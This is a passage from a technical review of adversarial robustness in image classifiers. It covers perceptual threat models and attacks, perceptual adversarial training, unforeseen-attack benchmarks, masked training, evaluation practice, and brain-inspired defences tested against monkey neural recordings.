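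| Budget (levels out of 255) | Pictures flagged as altered | d′ | Original label given | Loss, with upper limit | Model A accuracy | Model B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 96% | none | 82% | 76% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.32 | 96% | 0 (2.3) | 74% | 71% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.97 | 95% | 1 (3.4) | 64% | 63% |
| 8 | 85% | 1.88 | 93% | 3 (5.6) | 44% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 2.72 | 84% | 12 (15.4) | 12% | 27% |

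The upper limit is a one-sided 95% limit, calculated as the loss plus 1.645 standard errors. At 8/255 the estimated loss is three points, but the true loss could be more than five, so for now the site can justify only 4/255. If it repeated the test with 1,000 pictures and got the same percentages, the upper limit at 8/255 would fall to 4.7 points and the site could justify that budget. If the attacker had to stay unnoticed, the budget would have to be below 4/255, because d′ at 4/255 is already just above 0.95, the value that corresponds to a just-noticeable difference.

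The budget also affects which model looks better. Model A is slightly ahead at 4/255, while model B leads by six points at 8/255 and by 15 at 16/255. At 16/255, however, people no longer give many of the pictures their original label, so some of B's extra "correct" answers may be wrong. At 8/255, B is six points better on attacked pictures but six points worse on ordinary ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than half of all uploads are attacks.

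Finally, the site inspects 200 of the pictures that fooled model B at 8/255 and finds that 12 no longer fit their original label. That is 6% of B's errors, or about three percentage points of accuracy.

### Signs of a badly chosen budget

- The budget comes from another norm, resolution or dataset, and nobody has tested it on the new pictures.
- A paper calls the change imperceptible but gives no detection rate and no false-alarm rate.
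- Two pictures with different labels are less than twice the budget apart. No model can then be robust at both.
- Someone with an image editor can change a picture's label without exceeding the budget.
- The model gives attacked pictures their original label more often than people do. It is then probably ignoring changes that matter.
- Accuracy collapses just beyond the chosen value, although nothing about the attacker suggests a limit there.
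- An L∞ budget is 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the reported accuracy is still well above chance. The attack is then too weak, because a uniform grey picture would have done better.

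## Attacking and training under a perceptual constraint

Adversarial training mainly protects a model against the kind of change it was trained on. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand L∞ changes of 8/255. It kept 49.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks, but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the image. They proposed training against every kind of change that people cannot see, using LPIPS to approximate human perception.

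### The neural perceptual threat model

Ideally, the attacker could submit any picture that people cannot tell from the original, but no program can compute that set. The neural perceptual threat model replaces it with the set of pictures within a bounded distance in a network's activations. For a picture $x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker may submit any $\tilde x$ with

$$d(x,\tilde x) = \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

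Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of activations from several layers, scaled as in LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights that LPIPS normally learns from human choices, and they take the square root of the summed differences. A limit of 0.5 on their scale therefore cannot be compared with ordinary LPIPS values.

This threat model describes an attacker who has to go unnoticed. It doesn't cover visible changes that don't change the correct label, such as conspicuous stickers on a road sign.

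To check the substitution, Laidlaw and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The pictures came from ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for a second, then said whether the pictures were the same or different. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

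The study covered two new attacks and five existing ones. The existing attacks were L∞, L2, one that changes the coefficients JPEG uses to store a picture, one that warps the picture (StAdv), and one that remaps its colours (ReColorAdv). Each attack had a small, a medium and a large budget.

| Attack | Called different, small budget | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
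| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual projected gradient descent (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

With AlexNet activations, the average distance for each attack and budget had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence that the threat model closely matches human perception, but plain L2 distance already reached 0.88, according to their conference slides. Both correlations are computed from 21 averages, so they are weak evidence about individual pictures. Within each attack, a larger budget also raises both the distance and the share of people who see a difference, so even a crude distance should correlate well.

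The attacks in the last two rows of the table had the same limits on the same distance, yet at a limit of 0.5 people noticed one of them three times as often as the other. Limiting the distance therefore doesn't hold visibility constant. The more visible attack is the one that searches harder.

### Two attacks within the budget

Both new attacks are designed to raise the margin, the model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The model is wrong when the margin is above zero.

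Perceptual projected gradient descent adapts the standard attack. Under an L∞ budget, the best small step moves every value equally far, but here the same change to a pixel value may use up more of the budget in one part of the picture than in another. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how fast each activation changes with each pixel value. For a small step $\delta$, the activations move by about $J\delta$, so the attacker solves

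$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to } \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad \text{which gives} \quad \delta^* = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1} g\|_2} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Add a little random noise to the original.
2. Compute $g$ and approximate $\delta^*$. The Jacobian is too large to write out, so the program uses five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $J^\top J$ with a vector.
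3. Take the step. If the picture is now outside the budget, pull it back. One way is to move it along a straight line towards the original until it is inside. Another is to use Newton's method to look for a nearby picture that is inside.
4. Repeat from step 2.

An invented example with two pixels illustrates the formula. Suppose that raising the first pixel by one unit moves the activations by 2, that raising the second moves them by 0.5, and that both raise the margin equally fast. With $\eta = 0.1$, the best step changes the first pixel by 0.012 and the second by 0.194. The attack puts nearly all of the change in the second pixel because changing it adds less to the distance. This is the intended result if people don't notice changes to that pixel either, but if they do, the attack has exploited a flaw in the metric.

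The Lagrangian perceptual attack replaces the hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it:

$$\max_{\tilde x} \; \text{margin}(\tilde x) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\, d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

The penalty is zero within the budget and proportional to the excess beyond it. A small weight $\lambda$ lets the search go too far beyond the budget, while a large one can prevent it from finding errors, so the attack searches for a suitable $\lambda$.

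1. Start from the original plus a little noise, with $\lambda = 0.01$.
2. Follow the gradient of the whole expression for a set number of steps. Scale each step to move the picture a chosen distance in activations, which shrinks from $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of $\varepsilon$.
3. If the result is outside the budget, multiply $\lambda$ by ten. Run step 2 again, for five rounds in all.
4. If the picture is still outside at the end, pull it back.

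With 40 steps per round and AlexNet measuring the distance, this takes roughly 1,000 forward and backward passes through the two networks for each batch of pictures.

The Lagrangian attack is stronger at the same budget. Against a model trained to resist perceptual attacks, it succeeded on 98.4% of pictures at a budget of 0.5, compared with 68.6% for projected gradient descent. Much of that lead disappears when the two attacks are about equally visible. At a budget of 1, projected gradient descent succeeded on 91.8% of pictures, and people noticed 25% of its changes, close to the 27% they noticed for the Lagrangian attack at 0.5.

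### Perceptual Adversarial Training

Perceptual Adversarial Training solves the same min-max problem as ordinary adversarial training, but replaces the Lp bound with a bound on perceptual distance, $d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon$. The distance can be computed with a separate network, such as AlexNet, or with the model being trained. In the second case, the set of allowed images changes as the model learns.

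The full Lagrangian search would be very slow over thousands of training steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version. It runs the search once, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, and skips the step that projects the image back within the allowed perceptual distance. With ten steps and the model's own activations, it takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for ordinary projected gradient descent. Using an external network's activations instead raises this to 31 forward and 21 backward passes. Training with the model's own activations took about 12 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and about five days on four cards for ImageNet-100.

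They also attack only pictures the model already labels correctly, which saves time and improves accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, attacking every picture lowered that accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5%, but raised accuracy against the combined test attacks from 21.9% to 26.8%.

Skipping the pull-back lets some training images exceed the stated budget, so the model learns from stronger attacks than that budget allows. When Laidlaw and colleagues restored the pull-back at the same nominal budget of 0.5, accuracy against the combined attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the budget to 0.4 without the pull-back had almost the same effect. Most of the lost accuracy was against the warping attack. The method's headline result on CIFAR-10 therefore depends heavily on how far the training images are actually perturbed.

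### Accuracy against attacks left out of training

A picture counts towards the combined score only if the model labels it correctly under every test attack. The CIFAR-10 tests used L∞, L2, warping and recolouring attacks, and the ImageNet-100 tests added the JPEG attack. All the models are ResNet-50s, a common mid-sized network.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, all four attacks | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, all five attacks |
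|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| All test attacks, one at random per step | 85.2% | 0.7% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| All test attacks, worst one each time | 84.0% | 21.4% | not run | not run |
| Perceptual, model's own activations | 82.4% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet activations | 71.6% | 27.8% | 75.7% | 25.5% |

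On ImageNet-100, perceptual training more than doubles the best score of the Lp-trained models without using any of the test attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring how far the five attacks move pictures. The Lp distances vary widely, so an Lp budget would have to be huge to cover every attack. Distances in activations are similar across the attacks, so one moderate budget nearly covers them all.

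The model that scores 32.5% is substantially less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary model, getting 72.6% right, a drop of 16.5 points. But the AlexNet version does better than L2 training on both measures, with 75.7% against 75.3% on unaltered pictures and twice the combined score.

A model trained against one attack usually still resists that attack better than a perceptually trained model does. Against L∞ attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, L∞ training kept 49.0% accuracy and perceptual training kept 30.2%. Warping was an exception, with 64.5% accuracy for the AlexNet version of perceptual training and 53.9% for a model trained on warping. But when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the warping budget in training, the warping-trained model reached 76.1%. Some of the perceptual distance's apparent advantage may just come from training on larger changes.

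### Weaknesses inherited from the metric

Both kinds of error in LPIPS cause problems in training. If LPIPS assigns a large distance to an invisible change, that change falls outside the budget and the model never learns to resist it. Obvious changes with a small distance fall within the budget, so some training time may go to pictures that no longer resemble the original.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 model using distances computed from the activations of two networks, AlexNet and the model itself. They set the budget to 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for the model, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large.

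| Attack | Activations that set the limit | Accuracy, straight-line pull-back | Accuracy, Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Model's own | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| Lagrangian | Model's own | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| Lagrangian | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The model withstands perceptual attacks about half the time when its own activations define the limit on the attack, but almost never when AlexNet's do. Testing only with the model's own activations could therefore overstate its robustness. The model has learned to resist changes that are small by its own measure of similarity, and this hardly carries over to another network's measure.

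Most of the AlexNet-bounded pictures don't look obviously altered, so visible changes can't excuse the failures. At this budget the Lagrangian attack fooled a perceptually trained model on 98.4% of pictures, and people called only 27% of the pairs different. So at least 70% of the judgements must concern pictures that fooled the model and that the viewer took for the original. The defence falls short of its stated aim of robustness to imperceptible changes in general, but it does carry over to several other attacks.

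A more robust metric might help. Croce and colleagues' robust version of CLIP resists attacks far better than LPIPS does, but they tested it for comparing and retrieving images, and how well it would work for limiting perturbations during training is unknown.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Five test attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might try, and researchers who choose their own tests may favour their own method. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed a common benchmark, ImageNet-UA. Its first version used six attacks, including simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 on an attack meant that a model did as well as models trained against that attack.

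Their results with 100 ImageNet classes show that training against stronger L∞ attacks can make a model less robust to other attacks. Raising the training budget from 4 to 32 levels increased the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. The best L2-trained model averaged 50.7 on those six attacks.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) is the enlarged version. It keeps the original's date but tests models from as late as 2023. It includes nineteen attacks, and the main score uses eight of them. Each attack applies a visible effect and then adjusts the effect's settings by projected gradient descent. For example, the snow attack sets the brightness of individual flakes, and the wood attack overlays a pattern of rings resembling wood grain. The attacker has full access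 to the model, and the defender may not hide gradients or train on the test attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a human study to check that the effects leave the content recognisable.

| Model, tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes | Unaltered | L∞ attack at 4/255 | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
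| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

DINOv2 is a large network trained on a vast number of unlabelled images. It had the best average without the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually brings, but it did poorly against the L∞ attack.

Perceptual Adversarial Training still led on this benchmark, but only by a small margin. On 100 classes, a ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best Lp-trained one. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests, its average against attacks left out of training was about 15 points higher than that of L2 training. The two sets of attacks differ, and snow and coloured polygons are clearly visible, so Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on attacks beyond those it was meant to resist. Their test is more relevant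 to a defender who doesn't know which attacks to expect. Adding a penalty for variation in the model's high-level features raised the method's average on this benchmark to 29.5%.

A simpler combination, L∞ training with the data augmentation method PixMix, also worked well. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding PixMix to L∞ training at 4/255 raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%.

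All these averages weight the eight attacks equally, but an attacker has no reason to use them equally often. The L∞-trained ViT-base averages 25.8% accuracy but gets only 8.1% when the attack overlays coloured polygons, so an attacker who discovered this would use only that attack.

### Training on several attacks at once

A defender who can list the likely attacks might train on all of them. Training on the worst attack for each picture gave good results on CIFAR-10, but it took four times as long as perceptual training for about the same combined score, and the time grows with the number of attacks. Training on one randomly chosen attack per step takes less compute but barely helped.

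The Meta Noise Generator learns to produce useful training perturbations for several Lp norms. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it averaged 51.1% on their CIFAR-10 benchmark, against 21.4% for the best Lp-trained model. That baseline is hard to reconcile with other results in their paper, where Lp-trained networks of the same design scored 41.5% and 45.8%. Compared with those networks, the gain is between five and ten points. Lp training with about a thousand times as many images, all from an image generator, reached 51.5%.

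Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, call robustness to several kinds of attack still a fundamental challenge. They argue that colour attacks and Lp attacks pull a model's training in different directions. To first order, an attack's damage is proportional to the size of the loss gradient along the changes it can make. A model that ignores colour shifts must have no gradient in the colour directions. But it still has to tell the classes apart, so it needs a steeper gradient in the remaining directions, which helps an Lp attacker.

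As a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose the gradient $g$ must satisfy $0.6\,g_1 + 0.8\,g_2 \ge 1$ for the model to separate two classes. The shortest such gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with length 1. If the first direction is a colour shift that the model must ignore, then $g_1 = 0$ and the shortest gradient is $(0, 1.25)$, so a small L2 attack raises the loss by 25% more than before. The argument holds only if the useful direction partly overlaps with the colour directions, and only for small changes.

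Their CIFAR-100 results fit the argument. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

| Method | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy under colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP, designed for several Lp norms | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| Meta Noise Generator | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

TaFD, their own method, tries to avoid the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. Lp perturbations are mostly fine-grained, while colour attacks make broad, smooth changes. A small classifier predicts which group an input belongs to, and the network then filters the image's spatial frequencies and processes it with a set of parameters, both matched to that group. This gives the most balanced result of the three, but accuracy against L∞ attacks is little more than half of RAMP's. TaFD also learns its groups from known attacks, so these figures don't show how well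 it would work against a new one.

Laidlaw and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small networks trained on little data. Against L∞ attacks at 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey is about two and a half times as accurate as Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained model. Scores across different kinds of attack have improved less. Models with large-scale pretraining do best on Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, but even the top model fails on nearly three in four attacked images.

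### Leaving the informative regions alone

The loss of ordinary accuracy led Redgrave and Czajka to a different approach. They start from the theory that some features predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to disturb, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them. Their method, Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training, keeps the training perturbations away from the regions that matter for recognising the object, so the model can still use such features there.

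The program makes an ordinary adversarial perturbation $\delta$ and multiplies it by a mask:

$$\delta' = \delta \cdot (1-M(x)).$$

The map $M(x)$ is 1 where the picture is informative and 0 elsewhere, so the informative pixel values don't change. A person can draw the map, or a program can derive it from an adversarially trained network. Redgrave and Czajka's program takes the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for at least half of the total gradient. For bird photographs, they also used human-drawn outlines of the birds.

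They tested the models with AutoAttack, which could change every pixel. The budgets in the table are in brightness levels out of 255. Friendly adversarial training, one of the methods they compared, trains on the mildest perturbations that still cause an error.

| Pictures and network | Training | Unaltered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |
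| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Masked, automatic maps | 82.3% | 77.7% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Standard adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Masked, automatic maps | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | Standard adversarial | 37.4% | 30.8% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | Friendly adversarial | 60.7% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
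| Birds, DenseNet-121 | Masked, human outlines | 58.3% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | Masked, automatic maps | 63.3% | 50.1% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% |

Masking improved accuracy on unaltered pictures in every comparison with standard adversarial training. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, it also improved accuracy against attacks of every size. On the larger one, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points on unaltered pictures but lowered it by 9.0 points at 8/255. By the break-even formula for mixed inputs, this masked model makes fewer errors than the unmasked one only if attacks at 8/255 make up less than about 20% of the inputs. Redgrave and Czajka put more weight on small attacks because alert viewers in their survey spotted most changes at 8/255, but this reason applies only if the attacker must stay unnoticed.

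Some of the comparison methods also look weak. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, reached 26.7% at 8/255 on the WideResNet here, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues got 52.5% with it on a ResNet-50. The networks and settings differ, but the gap is large enough that better tuning could probably shrink masking's advantage.

The results for human outlines are the most interesting for anyone hoping to use human perception in training, but they are mildly disappointing. Friendly adversarial training, which needs no maps, beat the outlines on both bird networks tested, at every budget and on unaltered pictures. An outline records where the bird is but not which parts of it a person used to name the species, so using human perception in training has not yet been fully tested. Masking may also have a benefit that Redgrave and Czajka did not measure. An attack that can't change the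 object is less likely to turn it into something else, so training should include fewer wrong labels.

### Attacking such a defence fairly

An evaluation should hold every model to the same budget. A perceptual budget should be measured with a fixed outside network that was not used in training, because the same limit on distance in a model's own activations means something different for each model. Results that use the model's own activations are also worth reporting, but only alongside results from the outside network.

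The attacker should have full access to the model and use the full Lagrangian search. The faster version used in training is unsuitable because it can exceed the perceptual budget. Results also depend on how an attack brings images back within the budget. Changing this step in AlexNet-bounded projected gradient descent lowered the accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' model from 45.2% to 28.7%. The evaluator should therefore run all the variants and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every one. The L2-trained ImageNet-100 model had at least 22.8% accuracy against each of five attacks separately, but it classified only 12.3% of images correctly under all five.

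Some defenses need to be tested with attacks adapted to their design. TaFD makes a hard choice between sets of parameters, which has no useful gradient, so Xie and colleagues substitute a smooth approximation when they compute the attack's gradients. Anyone who repeats their test should do the same. Tests of masked training must use an attack that can alter the protected regions, as AutoAttack could.

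The test should also include attacks that played no part in designing the defence. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside eleven of their nineteen attacks for tuning, so that researchers can adjust a defence without seeing the eight used for the final evaluation. The comparison should also include Lp-trained models at several perturbation budgets each. Otherwise a new method may score higher only because it was trained on larger changes.

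Finally, people should look at the pictures that fooled the model, and the evaluator should set aside any whose correct label has changed. If most viewers say a remaining picture looks the same as the original, the model has failed under the threat model it was built for. If they see an obvious change, the metric allowed a change it should have excluded, though the model is still wrong about the picture.

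## Using biological vision to build and test robust models

Faint adversarial noise can make a network give a wrong answer without changing what a person sees. Some researchers have therefore tried to make networks more robust by copying parts of the visual system. Others compare robust networks with brain recordings and people's answers to test whether adversarial training has made the networks process pictures as people do.

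The visual system processes images in stages. Light-sensitive cells in the retina turn the image into electrical signals. The primary visual cortex, or V1, detects simple features such as edges at a particular angle. Later areas combine these into more complex patterns, and neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) respond to things like faces and whole objects. Macaque monkeys have a similar visual system, and researchers can record from their neurons with implanted electrodes.

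### A front end modelled on V1

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) found that networks with an internal layer that closely matched V1 recordings were more robust to attack. They then built VOneNet, which puts a fixed simulation of V1, called the VOneBlock, in front of an ordinary network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) lists the VOneBlock's parts.

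1. The block compares each part of the picture with a set of Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade out towards their edges. The program draws their angles, stripe widths and sizes at random from the values that neuroscientists have measured in V1.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only if the stripes line up with the light and dark parts of the picture. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to stripes of the right angle and width wherever they fall within the patch.
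3. The block adds random noise that grows with the response, as in real neurons. If the variance equals the average, a response of 100 typically varies by about 10 and a response of 4 by about 2.

In the classical model, a complex cell combines two filters, $G_1$ and $G_2$, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

$$\text{simple} = \max(0,\; G_1 \cdot x), \qquad \text{complex} = \sqrt{(G_1 \cdot x)^2 + (G_2 \cdot x)^2} .$$

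Training adjusts only the network behind the block. The builder also has to choose how many degrees of the visual field the picture spans, because V1 filters are sized in degrees. The 2024 paper treated small pictures as two degrees wide instead of the usual eight, so that the stripes in its filters repeated between 1 and about 23 times across the picture.

On a benchmark that combined white-box attacks with ordinary image damage, VOneNets outperformed the networks they were based on by 18% and the best earlier defences by 3%. According to the NeurIPS (2020) summary of the referees' reports, the improvement on ordinary damage was marginal, the random noise contributed most to robustness, and referees had some concerns about how the researchers assessed robustness.

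Noise can make a defence look stronger than it is. The gradient changes every time the attacker computes it, so an attack may fail because it keeps moving in slightly wrong directions. An adaptive attacker, who tailors the attack to the defence, averages the gradient over several runs. Averaging ten runs cuts the random error to about a third of what it is in a single run.

Dapello and colleagues attacked their model in this way with up to 128 runs per step, which lowered its accuracy only slightly at a budget of 1/255. When they switched the noise off during the attack and the test, the model kept 70% of its gain in robustness. Adding similar noise to an ordinary network helped much less. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training the later layers on noisy, V1-like input.

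VOneNet survived these adaptive attacks only at small budgets. Some of the attacks used 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness level, and an ordinary image file cannot store a change that small. Strong attacks brought its accuracy to zero without any averaging. The evidence doesn't support using VOneNet alone at the standard budget of 8/255.

According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the VOneBlock's filters for fine stripes made the model less robust to white-box attacks but more robust to blur, so the block doesn't work simply by smoothing away fine noise. It also doesn't improve every kind of robustness. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that adding a VOneBlock to a network trained on blurred pictures didn't significantly change how well the network recognised filtered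 pictures.

### A sharp centre and blurred edges

The eye sees fine detail only in the fovea, a small pit in the retina that covers about two degrees of the visual field. A model can copy this by blurring the picture more towards its edges or sampling fewer points there. It can also ignore everything outside a chosen region. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence that removes the background and passes only the object to the network.

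If a model ignores part of an image, an attacker's changes there have no effect on it. For a model that uses only the middle quarter of a 224×224 image, the largest L2 change that can affect its output within an L∞ budget of 8/255 falls from 12.2 to 6.1. But the attacker can still change the object, and if the model has to find the object first, the attacker can also try to disrupt that step.

Blur is easier to get around. Suppose the model replaces each pixel with the average of a 5×5 block. If the attacker randomly raises or lowers each pixel by eight levels, the average typically changes by only 1.6 levels. Within the same budget, the attacker could raise all 25 pixels by eight levels, which changes the average by eight. An attacker who knows about the blur will therefore choose smooth changes.

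An attacker can still compute gradients through a fixed blur, as Elsayed and colleagues showed by optimising their perturbations through a model of the retina. Moving the centre of gaze at random makes the gradient noisy, but the attacker can average it over several positions.

### Training on monkey recordings

Researchers can also leave the network's design alone and train it to predict brain recordings. In outline, the training minimises

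$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{neurons}} ,$$

where the first term measures errors in classification, the second measures errors in predicting neural responses to pictures, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. A network called MTL-Monkey learned from ImageNet labels and macaque V1 recordings in this way. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* reports that such networks respond more to the important regions of a picture and less to noise. This is a plausible source of robustness, but it doesn't establish that the network would withstand an attack designed against it. In 2023, Dapello and other researchers reported that matching a network to recordings from monkey IT improved both its adversarial robustness and its agreement with human behaviour.

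*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* (2022) found the converse, that more robust networks match V1 better. This does not show which property causes the other. The paper also measured robustness only with L∞ perturbations of at most 1/1020, because larger ones would have reduced most of the networks to chance accuracy.

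### Gap junctions in the retina

Gap junctions are electrical connections between neighbouring cells. In the retina, they let current flow from a cell with a higher voltage to one with a lower voltage, which evens out small differences. Yue and colleagues built a filter on this principle, with one simulated cell per pixel. The voltage $V_i$ of cell $i$ follows

$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L (V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j - V_i) + I_i .$$

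Here $c$ is the cell's capacitance, $g_L$ and $E_L$ describe a current that returns the cell to its resting voltage, $g_{\text{gap}}$ is the strength of the gap junctions, $j$ runs over the neighbouring cells, and $I_i$ is the current produced by the pixel. The program simulates 300 milliseconds, records each cell's peak voltage, and rescales these values to form a new picture. It then passes the picture to an ordinary network, and training never changes the filter.

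According to the equation, if the current lasts long enough for the voltages to settle, a perturbation that raises every pixel equally passes through the filter at full strength, because neighbouring cells have equal voltages and no current flows between them. In a checkerboard perturbation, every cell differs from all four neighbours. With the researchers' values of 5 for $g_{\text{gap}}$ and 1.4 for $g_L$ (in nanosiemens), the filter weakens the checkerboard by a factor of $(1.4 + 8\times5)/1.4$, or about 30, compared with the uniform change. With gap junctions a tenth as strong, the factor is only about 4.

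Yue and colleagues tested three networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. They also trained versions on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network behind the filter | Single-step attack | Projected gradient descent | Single-step attack, after noise training | Projected gradient descent, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
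| ResNet-50 | 56.9% | 47.5% | 75.7% | 83.1% |
| VGG19 | 70.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Inception V3 | 56.0% | 43.6% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Two simpler defences, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, kept only about 20% accuracy against the single-step attack and 10% against projected gradient descent. The last two columns show that two of the networks were more accurate under the many-step attack than under the single-step one, even though an attacker who takes many small steps should do at least as well as one who takes a single step. This usually means that the attack is following a misleading gradient.

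In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues confirmed this by rewriting the filter as a 600-step neural network so that gradients could pass through it. The gain in robustness then disappeared under attack. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient, and point out that the brain sends no feedback from the cortex to the retina. This lack of feedback may affect how an animal learns, but it doesn't protect a computer model, because an attacker with a copy of the filter can compute the gradient whether or not the model uses it in training.

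Another of their measurements fits this explanation. The filter made errors harder to find: a search for the smallest change that fooled the filtered ResNet-50 took more than ten times as many steps as for other defences. But the change it found was not the largest of those compared.

### The sensitivity of monkey neurons

Copying the brain would be a promising route to robustness if neurons themselves resisted adversarial changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*. They used a network as a model of the neurons when they computed the attack. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recount that this approach found small pixel changes that strongly altered the activity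 of targeted neurons. One can measure the sensitivity of a neuron, or of a unit in a network, as

$$s = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} |\,r(x+\delta) - r(x)\,| ,$$

where $r(x)$ is its response to picture $x$. Guo and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained networks were already about as robust as the corresponding neurons.

The comparison favoured the neurons, because an attacker can use a network's exact gradient but has only an approximate model of the neurons. The neurons may therefore be more sensitive than any such experiment shows. If they are no more robust than adversarially trained units, training a network to imitate them has no obvious advantage over adversarial training.

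People can be hard to fool even if their individual neurons are sensitive. If a decision depends on the average response of 100 neurons, changing one neuron's response by four standard deviations changes the average by only 0.04 standard deviations. To change the average much, an attacker would have to push many neurons in the same direction at once. A model that copies single neurons would miss this protection if it comes from how later brain areas combine the neurons' responses.

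In their 2025 experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tried to control several neural sites at once. Each site was an electrode that usually picked up signals from several nearby neurons. They ran six two-day experiments on three monkeys.

1. On the first day, the researchers recorded how about ten IT sites responded to more than 10,000 photographs.
2. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to these responses, then used it to alter new photographs. One goal was to raise the activity of a chosen site while leaving the others unchanged.
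3. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs and compared the responses.

| Site | Normal range (spikes per second) | Average on altered pictures | Average rise, in standard deviations of the normal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
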